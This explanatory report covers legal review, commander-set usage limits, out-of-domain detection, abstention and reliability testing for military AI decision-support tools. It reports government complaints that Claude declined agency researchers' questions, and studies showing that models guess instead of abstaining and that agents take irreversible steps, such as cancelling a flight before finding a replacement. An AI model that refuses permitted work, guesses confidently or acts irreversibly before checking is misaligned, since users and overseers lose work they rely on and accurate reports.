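Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules.

Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, notes that lawyers still disagree about whether decision-support tools count as means and methods of warfare. One argument against this is that software that only informs a commander does not injure anyone, and armies do not ask for a legal review of every map. But a tool that ranks targets helps determine which vehicles a commander considers at all, so a fault in the ranking can change who dies. Rosen and Anderson-Samways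 want the legal review to be mandatory. Their case is convincing for software that recommends targets but much less so for software that counts shells, so it would make more sense to require review based on what a tool does than to include or exclude all decision support.

A review before adoption can only use what people know at that point. Kwik gives a hypothetical example of a language model that helps officers analyse targets. It does well in tests, but in the field, officers under pressure word their requests urgently. The model then favours speed over accuracy, so some of the targets the officers approve turn out to be civilian. Nobody had thought to list calmly worded requests as a condition of use.

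Kwik proposes reviewing the tool continually as reports come in from the field, so that every other unit changes what it does after the first such accident. He accepts that the first accident may be unavoidable, and does not claim that the law clearly requires this approach. It works only if somebody learns that the targets were civilian. In his example, an outside organisation finds this out after a month.

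### Limits that a commander sets

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) proposes that commanders decide when, where and in what context their units may use a decision-support tool. Commanders could reverse that decision, and would adjust or end the tool's use when changes on the ground were likely to affect its performance. The paper compares this to rules of engagement, which already let a commander tighten or relax the conditions for opening fire as a situation develops.

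An order might allow analysts to use the vehicle program's marks on the eastern valley in daylight until Friday, but require them to stop at the first snowfall or confirmed decoy. The expiry date makes somebody review the permission even if nothing obvious has changed.

Probasco and colleagues also want commanders to consider whether the unit is ready. They recommend qualifying the operators, certifying each unit frequently, and sharing records of the tool's performance with people who can analyse them. A unit that has replaced half its analysts might lose its certification even though the software is the same. CSET, which published a later version of the proposal, adds that forces should be ready to adjust the software's settings as conditions and their tolerance for risk change.

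Letting commanders change a tool's tested domain themselves is quicker than asking Washington for a new review, and they know the local conditions best. But a commander in the middle of a battle has a strong reason to want the tool, and cannot judge how well it works there just from knowing the local conditions. It would therefore be safer to let commanders narrow the domain on their own authority but require evidence, or at least another official's agreement, before they widen it.

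### The limits in Anthropic's contract

Suppliers can also write limits into their contracts. In 2026 such limits led to a public dispute over Claude, the language model US forces were using through Maven. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. But the Pentagon had adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

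The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits on 27 February. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Hegseth ruled under two laws that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, which barred its products from Pentagon contracts. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called the rejection a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports two of the government's complaints: Claude had declined to answer questions from an agency's researchers, and Anthropic had claimed that its terms of use did not allow a military operation that might take place. The government feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Anthropic replied that the ruling was arbitrary, exceeded the Pentagon's powers and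 violated the Constitution. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in use.

The courts split:

| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
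| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two judges to one |
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The appeals court held that the law before it does not require hostile intent, so it was enough that Claude's training could limit what the military could do with it. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the California court's permanent injunction still blocks the first ruling, while the Pentagon can keep excluding Anthropic under the second. By 13 November, Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's decision.

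Of the two limits, the ban on fully autonomous weapons more closely resembles a domain of use, because it can rest on evidence. A supplier may have no tests showing that its model can safely choose targets alone, and better tests could one day justify lifting the ban. Objections to mass surveillance usually do not rest on doubts about how well the software works, and a better test result would only make them stronger.

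Each side also has a reasonable point about who should decide. The supplier knows what it has tested, and a customer who can ignore that may use the product where it fails. The government answers to courts and voters for its military operations, and it can't plan them around how a company might later interpret a disputed phrase. A contract could require the supplier to state what it has tested and a named official to sign for any use beyond that. This would address gaps in the evidence but not a company's moral objections.

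Neither of Anthropic's limits covered the use most relevant to decision support. Claude helped generate targets in the Iran campaign, but people formally approved the attacks, so the ban on fully autonomous weapons did not obviously apply. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Suppliers may therefore be more reluctant to propose limits, including those based on ordinary test results.

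### Why people go outside the limits

Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that even the term "fully autonomous weapon" is open to dispute. Suppose software picks a target and attacks unless a tired officer cancels within five seconds. Under Directive 3000.09 this is still an autonomous weapon, because it can attack without further action by the officer. If the software waits for the officer to press a button, the weapon no longer counts as autonomous, although the officer may know no more about the target. A contract that limits only autonomous weapons could therefore cover the first weapon but not the second, so a better limit would also state what the officer has to check and how long that should take.

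Even a precise limit depends on somebody noticing when users cross it. If each of Maven's 100,000 users made ten requests a day and 1% of those requests were outside the permitted tasks (both rates are invented), users would break the limit 10,000 times a day. An auditor who read 300 requests chosen at random would expect to find about three violations, enough to show that users were crossing the limit. Without records of the requests, the army would learn about the violations only after something went wrong, if at all.

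People are more likely to use a tool for untested tasks when it is general-purpose. Probasco and colleagues describe demonstrations in which one language-model assistant identifies enemy units, looks up facts about countries, analyses intelligence, proposes plans and sends commands to a drone. An officer who has had twenty good summaries from such an assistant may feel comfortable asking it for a plan, even if nobody has tested its plans.

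The developer could replace the open text box with buttons for the tested tasks, or make the software refuse other requests. Buttons are easy to understand, but they remove much of the flexibility that people buy language models for. Refusals can come at a critical moment, as the Pentagon feared with Claude. A warning that lets the officer continue and records the decision is often a reasonable compromise for summaries and translations, but it is less suitable for attacks because an officer in a hurry may click through it. Software can also check for some kinds of unfamiliar input, so that the limit does not depend entirely on the user's memory.

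### When there is no time for a new test

Strict limits can also do harm, because the alternative to a tool untested in a given setting may be worse. Suppose an earthquake hits a region of mud-brick villages, and the only program that finds collapsed buildings in satellite pictures has been tested only in concrete cities. Of 10,000 buildings, 400 have collapsed, and rescue teams can visit 400 a day (the figures are invented). If the teams choose buildings at random, they will find about 16 of the collapsed ones on the first day. If they use the program and it works badly, so that half of the 400 buildings it marks have not collapsed, they will still find 200.

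It would be absurd to withhold the program because nobody has validated it on mud brick. A wrong mark sends the team on a wasted trip, and the team can see the mistake when it arrives. The main danger is that people will treat the unmarked buildings as safe, when 200 of them have also collapsed. But if an army attacked 400 marked trucks and half of the marks were wrong, it would hit 200 trucks by mistake and might never find out which ones.

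A memorandum on counter-drone weapons, which Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, also applies the argument about delay. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders are to weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using the weapon. If tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while they finish the paperwork. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the Pentagon had issued a "corrected copy" of the guidance.

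These rules are compatible with domain restriction, since they still require some test results and a new review after a material change. Much depends on which changes officials consider material. A move from desert to forest may hardly affect a device that jams a drone's radio, but could make one that recognises drones with a camera much less accurate. Applying the same rule to decision support would require a list, written before the emergency, of the changes that count as material for each kind of tool.

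Directive 3000.09 lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, and it sets no expiry date for such a waiver. American medical law is stricter. In a declared emergency, the FDA can authorise an unapproved product if it may be effective, its known and potential benefits outweigh the risks, and there is no adequate alternative. The agency can revoke the authorisation as evidence comes in. In March 2020 it authorised hydroxychloroquine for some hospital patients with COVID-19, and it revoked the authorisation 11 weeks later, when the drug seemed unlikely to work.

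A headquarters could write similar terms for a decision-support tool before an emergency. The terms would name the official who can approve emergency use, state how staff must check each output by other means, and end the permission after, say, 14 days. Staff would also record each case and what they later learn about it, so that whoever decides whether to renew the permission has some results from the new setting. If the permission simply continues, emergency use will become routine without having been tested.

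## Tools that detect cases outside their domain

Some limits take very little software to enforce. If testers validated a program only for camera A, in daylight, at heights of 1,000 to 3,000 metres, the program can read the camera, time and height from the data attached to each video and switch its marks off when any of them is outside the validated conditions. Snow is harder to check for because it isn't recorded in the attached data, so the software has to detect it from the picture.

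Out-of-domain detection is a check, built into or around a tool, that flags inputs unlike those used to validate the tool. If the tool then withholds its answer, researchers call this abstention. A tool can also abstain on a difficult case of a familiar kind. For example, a tool validated on pictures of desert roads can abstain on a blurred one.

### Four ways to flag a case

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it assumes |
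|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | The probability the tool gives its best answer | An answer if the probability is high enough, otherwise a flag | Confidence falls when the tool is likely to be wrong |
| Distance from known data | The new picture and stored training pictures | A flag if even the nearest stored pictures are too far away | Unfamiliar cases lie apart from familiar ones |
| Disagreement | Several models' answers to the same picture | A flag if the answers differ too much | The models make different mistakes |
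| Conformal prediction | The tool's probabilities, and a set of cases with known answers | A list of answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate | New cases come from the same source as the known ones |

Distance methods usually compare the lists of numbers that a network computes from each picture on the way to its answer. They rarely compare pictures pixel by pixel, because moving the camera a metre changes nearly every pixel. If the network never learned to represent snow, its numbers for a snowy field may be close to those for a sandy one.

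Disagreement between models can reveal cases outside their domain because of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found. In the earlier example, one program relied on the outlines of vehicles and another on their tracks. Both were right on 95% of desert pictures, so they could disagree on at most 10% of them. On snow pictures they were right 90% and 50% of the time, so they would disagree on at least 40%. But if every model relies on tracks, they will all make the same mistakes, and comparing them will not reveal the problem.

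Conformal prediction starts with pictures that analysts have labeled, say 999 of them. The program gives each possible answer a probability. For each picture, testers subtract the probability of the right answer from 1, so a high score means the program did badly. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and, for a 90% guarantee, take the 900th. If that score is 0.7, the program lists every answer for a new picture that has a probability of at least 0.3 (1 − 0.7). If it gives "vehicle" 95%, it lists only "vehicle". If it gives "vehicle" 60% and "no vehicle" 40%, it lists both, and an analyst decides.

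The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the 999 old pictures and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new picture's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This holds even for a bad model, which will list both answers more often.

### Answering fewer cases to make fewer errors

The share of cases a tool answers is its coverage. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers the error rate among the cases that remain. Suppose a program classifies 1,000 desert pictures as "vehicle" or "no vehicle" (the figures are invented):

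| Confidence needed to answer | Answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Passed to analysts | Of those, the program would have been right on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 850 | 51 | 6% | 150 | 101 |
| 95% | 600 | 12 | 2% | 400 | 312 |

A threshold of 50% excludes nothing, because the more probable of two answers always has a probability of at least 50%. The 2% in the bottom row doesn't include the analysts' mistakes. If they are wrong on 15% of the pictures they receive, the total number of errors is 100 with the threshold at 50%, about 74 at 80% and 72 at 95%. Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% gives the analysts 250 more pictures and removes only one or two errors, because the program was already about as good as they were on those pictures.

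*Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) calculates *effective reliability* by subtracting the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones and dividing by the total number of cases. The three rows score 0.80, 0.75 and 0.58, so by this measure the program should never abstain. If one wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, the order reverses. No threshold is best for every use, and a score that combines right answers, wrong answers and abstentions includes a judgment about harm.

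The table also applies only to the desert. On snow, the program might answer 500 of 1,000 pictures at the 95% threshold and get 150 of them wrong. Its users would notice that it was answering less often, but not that its error rate had risen from 2% to 30%, unless somebody collected the right answers.

### Confidence under shift

Researchers can measure whether a model's confidence falls when it should. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared several methods on images, text and advertising data. For two of the image collections, they distorted the pictures in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortion increased. Recalibrating a model on ordinary data worked well for ordinary pictures but helped less on heavily distorted ones.

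Groups of separately trained networks held up best when these pictures were heavily distorted, and a group of five gave most of the benefit. In another test, Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits and then showed them letters. No answer could be right, yet most methods gave high confidence. The Air Force's missile program was another example of the same failure.

These networks are old, and later detectors do reasonably well on standard tests. However, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) suggest in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that this may be partly because the familiar and unfamiliar data in those tests have properties that make detection easier. Many tests pair two plainly different collections of pictures, whereas an army may need to distinguish dry farmland from slightly wetter farmland.

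Conformal prediction does not escape the problem, because a change of setting breaks exchangeability. Suppose 5% of the labelled pictures show snow, and the program's list includes the right answer for 92% of desert pictures and 52% of snow pictures. The average is 90%, as promised. If 80% of the new pictures show snow, it is

0.20 × 92% + 0.80 × 52% = 60%.

Reweighting the labelled pictures can correct for this, but it has the same limits here as it does for accuracy. Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only on average over all cases, so a commander cannot read it as a 90% chance for the particular truck on the screen.

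All four methods can also miss a change in what an input means. In the earlier example of the pickup trucks, the pictures may be identical in both provinces, so a detector that uses only the pictures cannot detect the change. Mukundan and colleagues similarly point out that a job applicant may closely resemble past applicants in everything an employer records but differ in something important that it does not record.

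### When no method can learn the difference

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends Fang's *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), examines when a learning method can be guaranteed to succeed. The method is trained only on familiar cases and must later flag unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable if, as the training set grows, the method's error approaches the lowest achievable by any available rule, in every situation the method is meant to cover.

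Consider only the choice between accepting a case and flagging it. Let α be the share of new cases that are unfamiliar. Fang and colleagues prove that, if α could take any value, learning requires

lowest overall error = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar cases + α × lowest error on unfamiliar cases.

A rule that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar cases, and a rule that flags everything makes none on unfamiliar cases, so the right-hand side is zero. But if some pictures of pickup trucks could come from either the old province or the new one, any rule will be wrong about one of the provinces, whether it accepts or flags those pictures. The left-hand side is therefore above zero, and detection is not learnable.

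The best rule accepts the truck if nearly all future pictures come from the old province, and flags it if nearly all come from the new one. The training pictures are the same in both cases, so no method can use them to decide between the two rules.

Learning to tell unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones can be impossible even if no picture could belong to both groups. The training examples leave gaps, and a new picture in a gap could be of a familiar kind that the training set lacked or of an unfamiliar kind. Fang and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, a standard type of neural network can learn to detect unfamiliar cases only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but there are far too many possible pictures for this to help much in practice.

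Garov and Chaudhuri found a more useful condition. Detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar case lies more than some fixed distance from every familiar one. A detector given this distance can accept any case that close to a familiar example and flag the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar case, and it will wrongly flag familiar cases less often as examples accumulate. A photograph of a cat among satellite pictures would probably meet the condition, but a decoy painted to look like a tank probably would not.

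These theorems rule out a guarantee that a detector will work in every situation, but a detector may still work well in a particular place. Fang and colleagues conclude that people should not expect one detector to work everywhere. An army would therefore have to test the detector as well as the tool under all the conditions it expects, including snow and new cameras.

### Whether language models can tell when they do not know

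A language model accepts almost any text, so unfamiliar inputs are harder to identify. Researchers usually test whether the model declines questions it cannot answer reliably. IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* describes an OpenAI study that attributes models' guessing partly to how tests are scored. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On one set of factual questions, a small GPT-5 model appeared less accurate than OpenAI's o4-mini. But it declined more questions and made fewer mistakes than o4-mini, which gave wrong answers 75% of the time.

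*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer. One question gave a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asked how much to give her, but did not state her weight. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at declining to answer. Training two open models to reason at length reduced abstention by 24% on average. Some models expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. On a set of medical questions with missing information, models almost never abstained.

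Telling the models to watch for such questions helped. The models in that study, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, but later work cited in *PhantomBench* (2026) also found that training models to reason makes them worse at abstaining. *PhantomBench* tested models on invented concepts and found that their behaviour reliably predicted how they handle rare real ones. Invented concepts could therefore help testers who have too few real examples of, say, an unusual weapon.

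Newer models vary widely. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, asks factual questions and scores each model by its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. It also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. The figures below follow from the published scores, which are rounded. The first row comes from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* and uses an older set of questions:

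| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 53% | 41% | 6% | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 36% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also far more wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one, as is surely true for most military uses. The hallucination rate alone would be a poor way to choose, because a model that declined every question would score 0%.

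*Know2Guess* (2026) measured how often small open models answer questions they should decline and decline questions they should answer. Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Llama-3-8B declined only 11% of the questions it should have. Qwen3.5-9B declined 92% of the questions it should have and only 6% of those it should have answered, so a model can improve at declining without refusing many more answerable questions. It still answered only 48% of the answerable questions correctly.

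Declining a factual question is also easier than stopping halfway through a job. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The tasks in each pair were nearly identical, but one contained a reason to stop, such as a file whose version did not match the official register. A pair counted only if the model handled both tasks correctly, so a model that always acted or always refused would have scored zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models succeeded on fewer than half.

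Some models took an irreversible step before reporting the problem. When asked to cancel a flight and book another, they cancelled first and then found no suitable replacement. Liu and colleagues also found that skill at completing tasks was largely independent of skill at abstaining, so a demonstration of a model completing tasks well is little evidence that it will stop when it should. They ran each task once per model and did not test models released since the summer of 2026.

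### What happens after a flag

Flagging a case as outside a tool's domain is useful only if somebody can handle the case without the tool. A second analyst may be no better at reading an image taken through cloud, and may need to request another from a different sensor. In the Thai eye clinics, patients whose photographs were rejected originally had to travel to a specialist.

False flags follow the same arithmetic as false alarms about vehicles. Suppose a program checks 10,000 squares of imagery a day and 1% are outside its domain. A detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest (invented figures again):

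| | Squares outside the domain | Correct flags | False flags | Hours of review at 30 flags an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 100 | 90 | 495 | 20 |
| After heavy snow | 8,000 | 7,200 | 100 | 243 |

Three analysts on eight-hour shifts could handle the ordinary day, but the snow would require 31. If only three are available, staff may be tempted to make the detector less sensitive just when most of its flags are correct. It would be better to decide in advance that, above a set number of flags, staff will stop using the program in the affected area and search the most important ground by eye.

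On the ordinary day, about 85% of the flags are false, so analysts have good reason to expect the next one to be false too and may dismiss it after a glance. A stricter detector that caught 70% of the unfamiliar squares and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise 169 flags instead of 585, and about 41% of them would be correct. But it would miss 30 unfamiliar squares a day instead of 10.

Flags can also increase automation bias if users assume that unflagged answers are right. After the snowfall, the original detector would leave 800 unfamiliar squares unflagged. Staff therefore also need to check a random sample of unflagged cases, preferably by judging each one before they see the program's answer.

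## How much testing rare, grave errors require

Staff who check a random sample of cases need to know how large the sample should be. If a targeting tool marks an ambulance as a rocket launcher once in 10,000 pictures, a sample of 100 will almost certainly show no such error. The required sample size is easiest to calculate for a test that finds no errors.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a tool fails on a share p of cases, and testers draw n cases independently from those it will meet in use. The chance that it gets all n right is (1 − p)^n. The testers want to rule out any failure rate that would make such a good result unlikely, and by convention "unlikely" means a chance below 5%. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

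p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Trials, all correct | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or 1 in 330 |
| 10,000 | 0.03%, or 1 in 3,300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The 95% confidence means that a tool with a failure rate above the limit would pass the test no more than 5% of the time. The chance that a tool that passes is safe may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely the tool was to be safe before the test.

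Good tools often fail such a test too. A tool that errs once in 20,000 cases has half the error rate the claim allows, but only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without an error. To give it about an 80% chance of passing, testers would need roughly 194,000 trials and would have to allow up to 12 errors. They also have to set the number of trials and allowed errors beforehand. If they plan 30,000 trials but extend the test to 47,400 whenever they see one error (enough to support the same claim had one error been allowed from the start), a tool with an error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

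The trials must also be independent. Frames from the same video may not be, like solutions to the same problem in DASH-2, so 300 frames from each of 100 videos may count as only 100 trials, which would give a limit of 3%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) addresses cases where testers can't be sure of independence.

### A rare kind of case behind a good average

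A tool can have a low overall failure rate and still fail often on a rare kind of case. Suppose one truck in 1,000 carries a displaced family with their furniture under a tarpaulin. A random test of 10,000 trucks will include about ten of these. If the tool gets all 10,000 right, its overall failure rate is probably below 0.03%, but ten correct results are too few to rule out a failure rate of 26% on the families' trucks. That would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall rate, which could therefore still be below 0.03%.

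To show that the tool fails on fewer than 1% of the families' trucks, testers need to try it on 299 of them without an error. Finding that many by random sampling would take about 299,000 trucks. If only one truck in 10,000 were of this kind, a random test of 10,000 trucks would have a 37% chance of including none.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software that people's lives depend on. They used a common target for aircraft, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. A system that meets this target fails about once in 10 billion hours, so testers running a single copy would expect to wait over a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would expect to wait 114 years.

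Testing can still take far too long if engineers fix each fault as they find it and extrapolate the improvement, as was usually proposed. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% after six fixes. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fix takes more testing and improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) reports the same pattern in a command and control system, whose estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold.

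Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, for someone with no prior opinion of a program, t₀ hours without a failure imply a chance of t₀ / (t₀ + t) that it will run another t hours without one. A program that has run cleanly for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. A supplier's good record adds little, since on the same reasoning ten successes in ten earlier projects would give the next project an 11/12 chance of success, or about 92%. They warned that nobody could use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another.

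Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied the clean-test formula to driverless cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, 100 cars would have to drive continuously for about 12.5 years, covering 275 million miles without a death. To show that they are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting that difference if it exists, the same 100 cars would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years.

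Kalra and Paddock were asking whether anyone could establish that autonomous cars are safe before allowing large numbers of them on the road, according to Strigini (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Strigini was replying to a critic who called their figures silly because 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day would cover billions of miles in a few years. Measuring safety that way would expose the public to the cars before anyone had established that they were safe.

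Decision-support tools avoid part of this problem. Butler and Finelli noted one exception to their conclusion, a system that receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If aircraft software made one decision a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing to their target would take 1.3 years. A headquarters can likewise run 30,000 old pictures through a targeting tool in an afternoon. But somebody also has to establish the right answer for each picture. At an hour per picture, this would occupy about 17 analysts for a year, and in war the right answer is often unknown.

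The amount of testing required also depends on the failure rate being claimed. Testing cannot feasibly demonstrate a rate of one in a billion, whereas demonstrating one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their own earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish.

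### Testing the dangerous cases on purpose

In the truck example, testers can save most of the effort by oversampling, which means deliberately collecting 299 families' trucks. This directly measures performance on the cases that matter most. It works only for kinds of case that testers have thought of, and only if the examples resemble those in the new setting. Three hundred trucks photographed at one border crossing in June may look too alike to represent the trucks found there.

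If testers also want the overall failure rate, they can use importance sampling. They draw dangerous cases more often than these occur in reality, then reweight the results as in the desert and snow example. Suppose low sun and dust coincide in one picture in 10,000, and the tool fails on 20% of those pictures (invented figures). A random test of 10,000 pictures would contain about one. If testers use a simulator to make half of the 10,000 pictures dusty with low sun, they will see about 1,000 failures among 5,000. Each gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so these conditions contribute

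1,000 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.00002,

or two failures per 100,000 pictures. The sampling error is only about 6% of this figure, a precision that random testing could reach only with tens of millions of pictures.

That precision depends on the accuracy of the "one in 10,000" figure. If low sun and dust coincide ten times as often in the new setting, the combination will cause failures ten times as often there. The simulated dust must also cause errors in the same way as real dust.

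Another approach is to count a more common event that can lead to the grave one. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, proposed counting crashes instead of deaths, because driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 1.6 million miles without a crash would show that driverless cars crash no more often than human drivers report crashing, and that 100 cars could drive that far in about a month. This would be evidence about deaths only if driverless cars' crashes are no more likely to kill than human drivers' crashes. An army could similarly count the wrong targets that officers reject, but it would have to assume that officers in the new setting catch the same share of wrong targets.

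### When the mix of cases changes

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes reweighting existing test results to match the mix of cases expected in use. If the test contained no failures, the estimated failure rate is zero for every mix, so testers also need an upper limit on the failure rate.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, provide one. It suits tools that respond to separate requests, each of which falls into one of several known classes. Let pᵢ be the share of class i in the test, pᵢ′ its share in use, and fᵢ the tool's failure rate on that class. The failure rate in use is the sum of pᵢ′ × fᵢ, which equals the sum of (pᵢ′/pᵢ) × pᵢ × fᵢ. Replacing every ratio with the largest one can only increase the total, so

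failure rate in use ≤ largest pᵢ′/pᵢ × failure rate in the test.

Testers then put the upper limit from the clean test on the right-hand side. For an invented targeting tool:

| Scene | Share of the test | Share in the new setting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 90% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Village | 9% | 30% | 3.3 |
| Military and civilian lorries together | 1% | 10% | 10 |

After 30,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate in the test setting is one in 10,000. Mixed traffic is the type of scene whose share of cases grows most in the new setting, by a factor of 10. All the tool's failures could occur in those scenes, so the limit in the new setting is one in 1,000. The test included only 300 mixed-traffic scenes, so it can't rule out a 1% failure rate on them. They make up a tenth of cases in the new setting, where that rate would produce one failure in every 1,000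 cases.

A better plan would have used 10,000 scenes of each kind. The largest ratio would then be 0.60 / 0.333, or 1.8, and the limit would be 1.8 failures in 10,000. The ratio could never exceed three, so no mix of the three kinds of scene could raise the limit above three in 10,000. Under the first plan, an opponent who always drove among civilian lorries would raise the ratio to 100 and the limit to 1%. Bishop makes the general point in *A Critical-System Assurance Manifesto* that extra tests of rare cases make the limit less sensitive to changes in the mix.

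The method assumes that the failure rate within each class stays the same, so villages in the new country must be no harder for the tool than those in the test. Like reweighting, it also provides no information about a class that the test left out. Bishop gives the example of nuclear protection systems, where a safety analysis lists the faults that can occur and estimates how often they will, but an army has no such list of what an opponent will do.

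An earlier method (Bishop 2002, *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*) adjusts the limit according to how often each part of a program's code runs. This helps less with a neural network that performs much the same calculations on every picture, so testers have to define the classes by what the pictures show.

### What simulated trials can add

With a simulator, testers can run millions of trials and search for failures automatically. But if a search finds none, testers can't claim an upper limit of 3/n on the failure rate, because the cases searched are not a random sample of those that arise in use.

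Random simulated trials do give an upper limit on the failure rate, but only for the simulated world. Suppose one real case in 1,000 involves something the simulator leaves out, such as smoke from a burning tyre. The tool could fail every time this happens, so even a billion simulated trials without a failure can't support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 real cases. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, and that the main doubts were now about the test equipment and the method for deciding which answers are right.

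Armed forces need simulation partly because they run few live tests. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) warn in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* that small samples and overlooked scenarios can leave military tests incomplete. They propose combining evidence from models and tests that differ in realism. To combine it, testers would need the comparisons between simulated and physical tests that DOT&E wants, and those comparisons would have to include conditions like those in the new setting.

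### Starting from what people already believe

All the limits so far leave out what people knew about the tool before the test. A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which describes how likely each failure rate seemed beforehand, and updates it with the results. But when a test contains no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and few people can justify a complete one.

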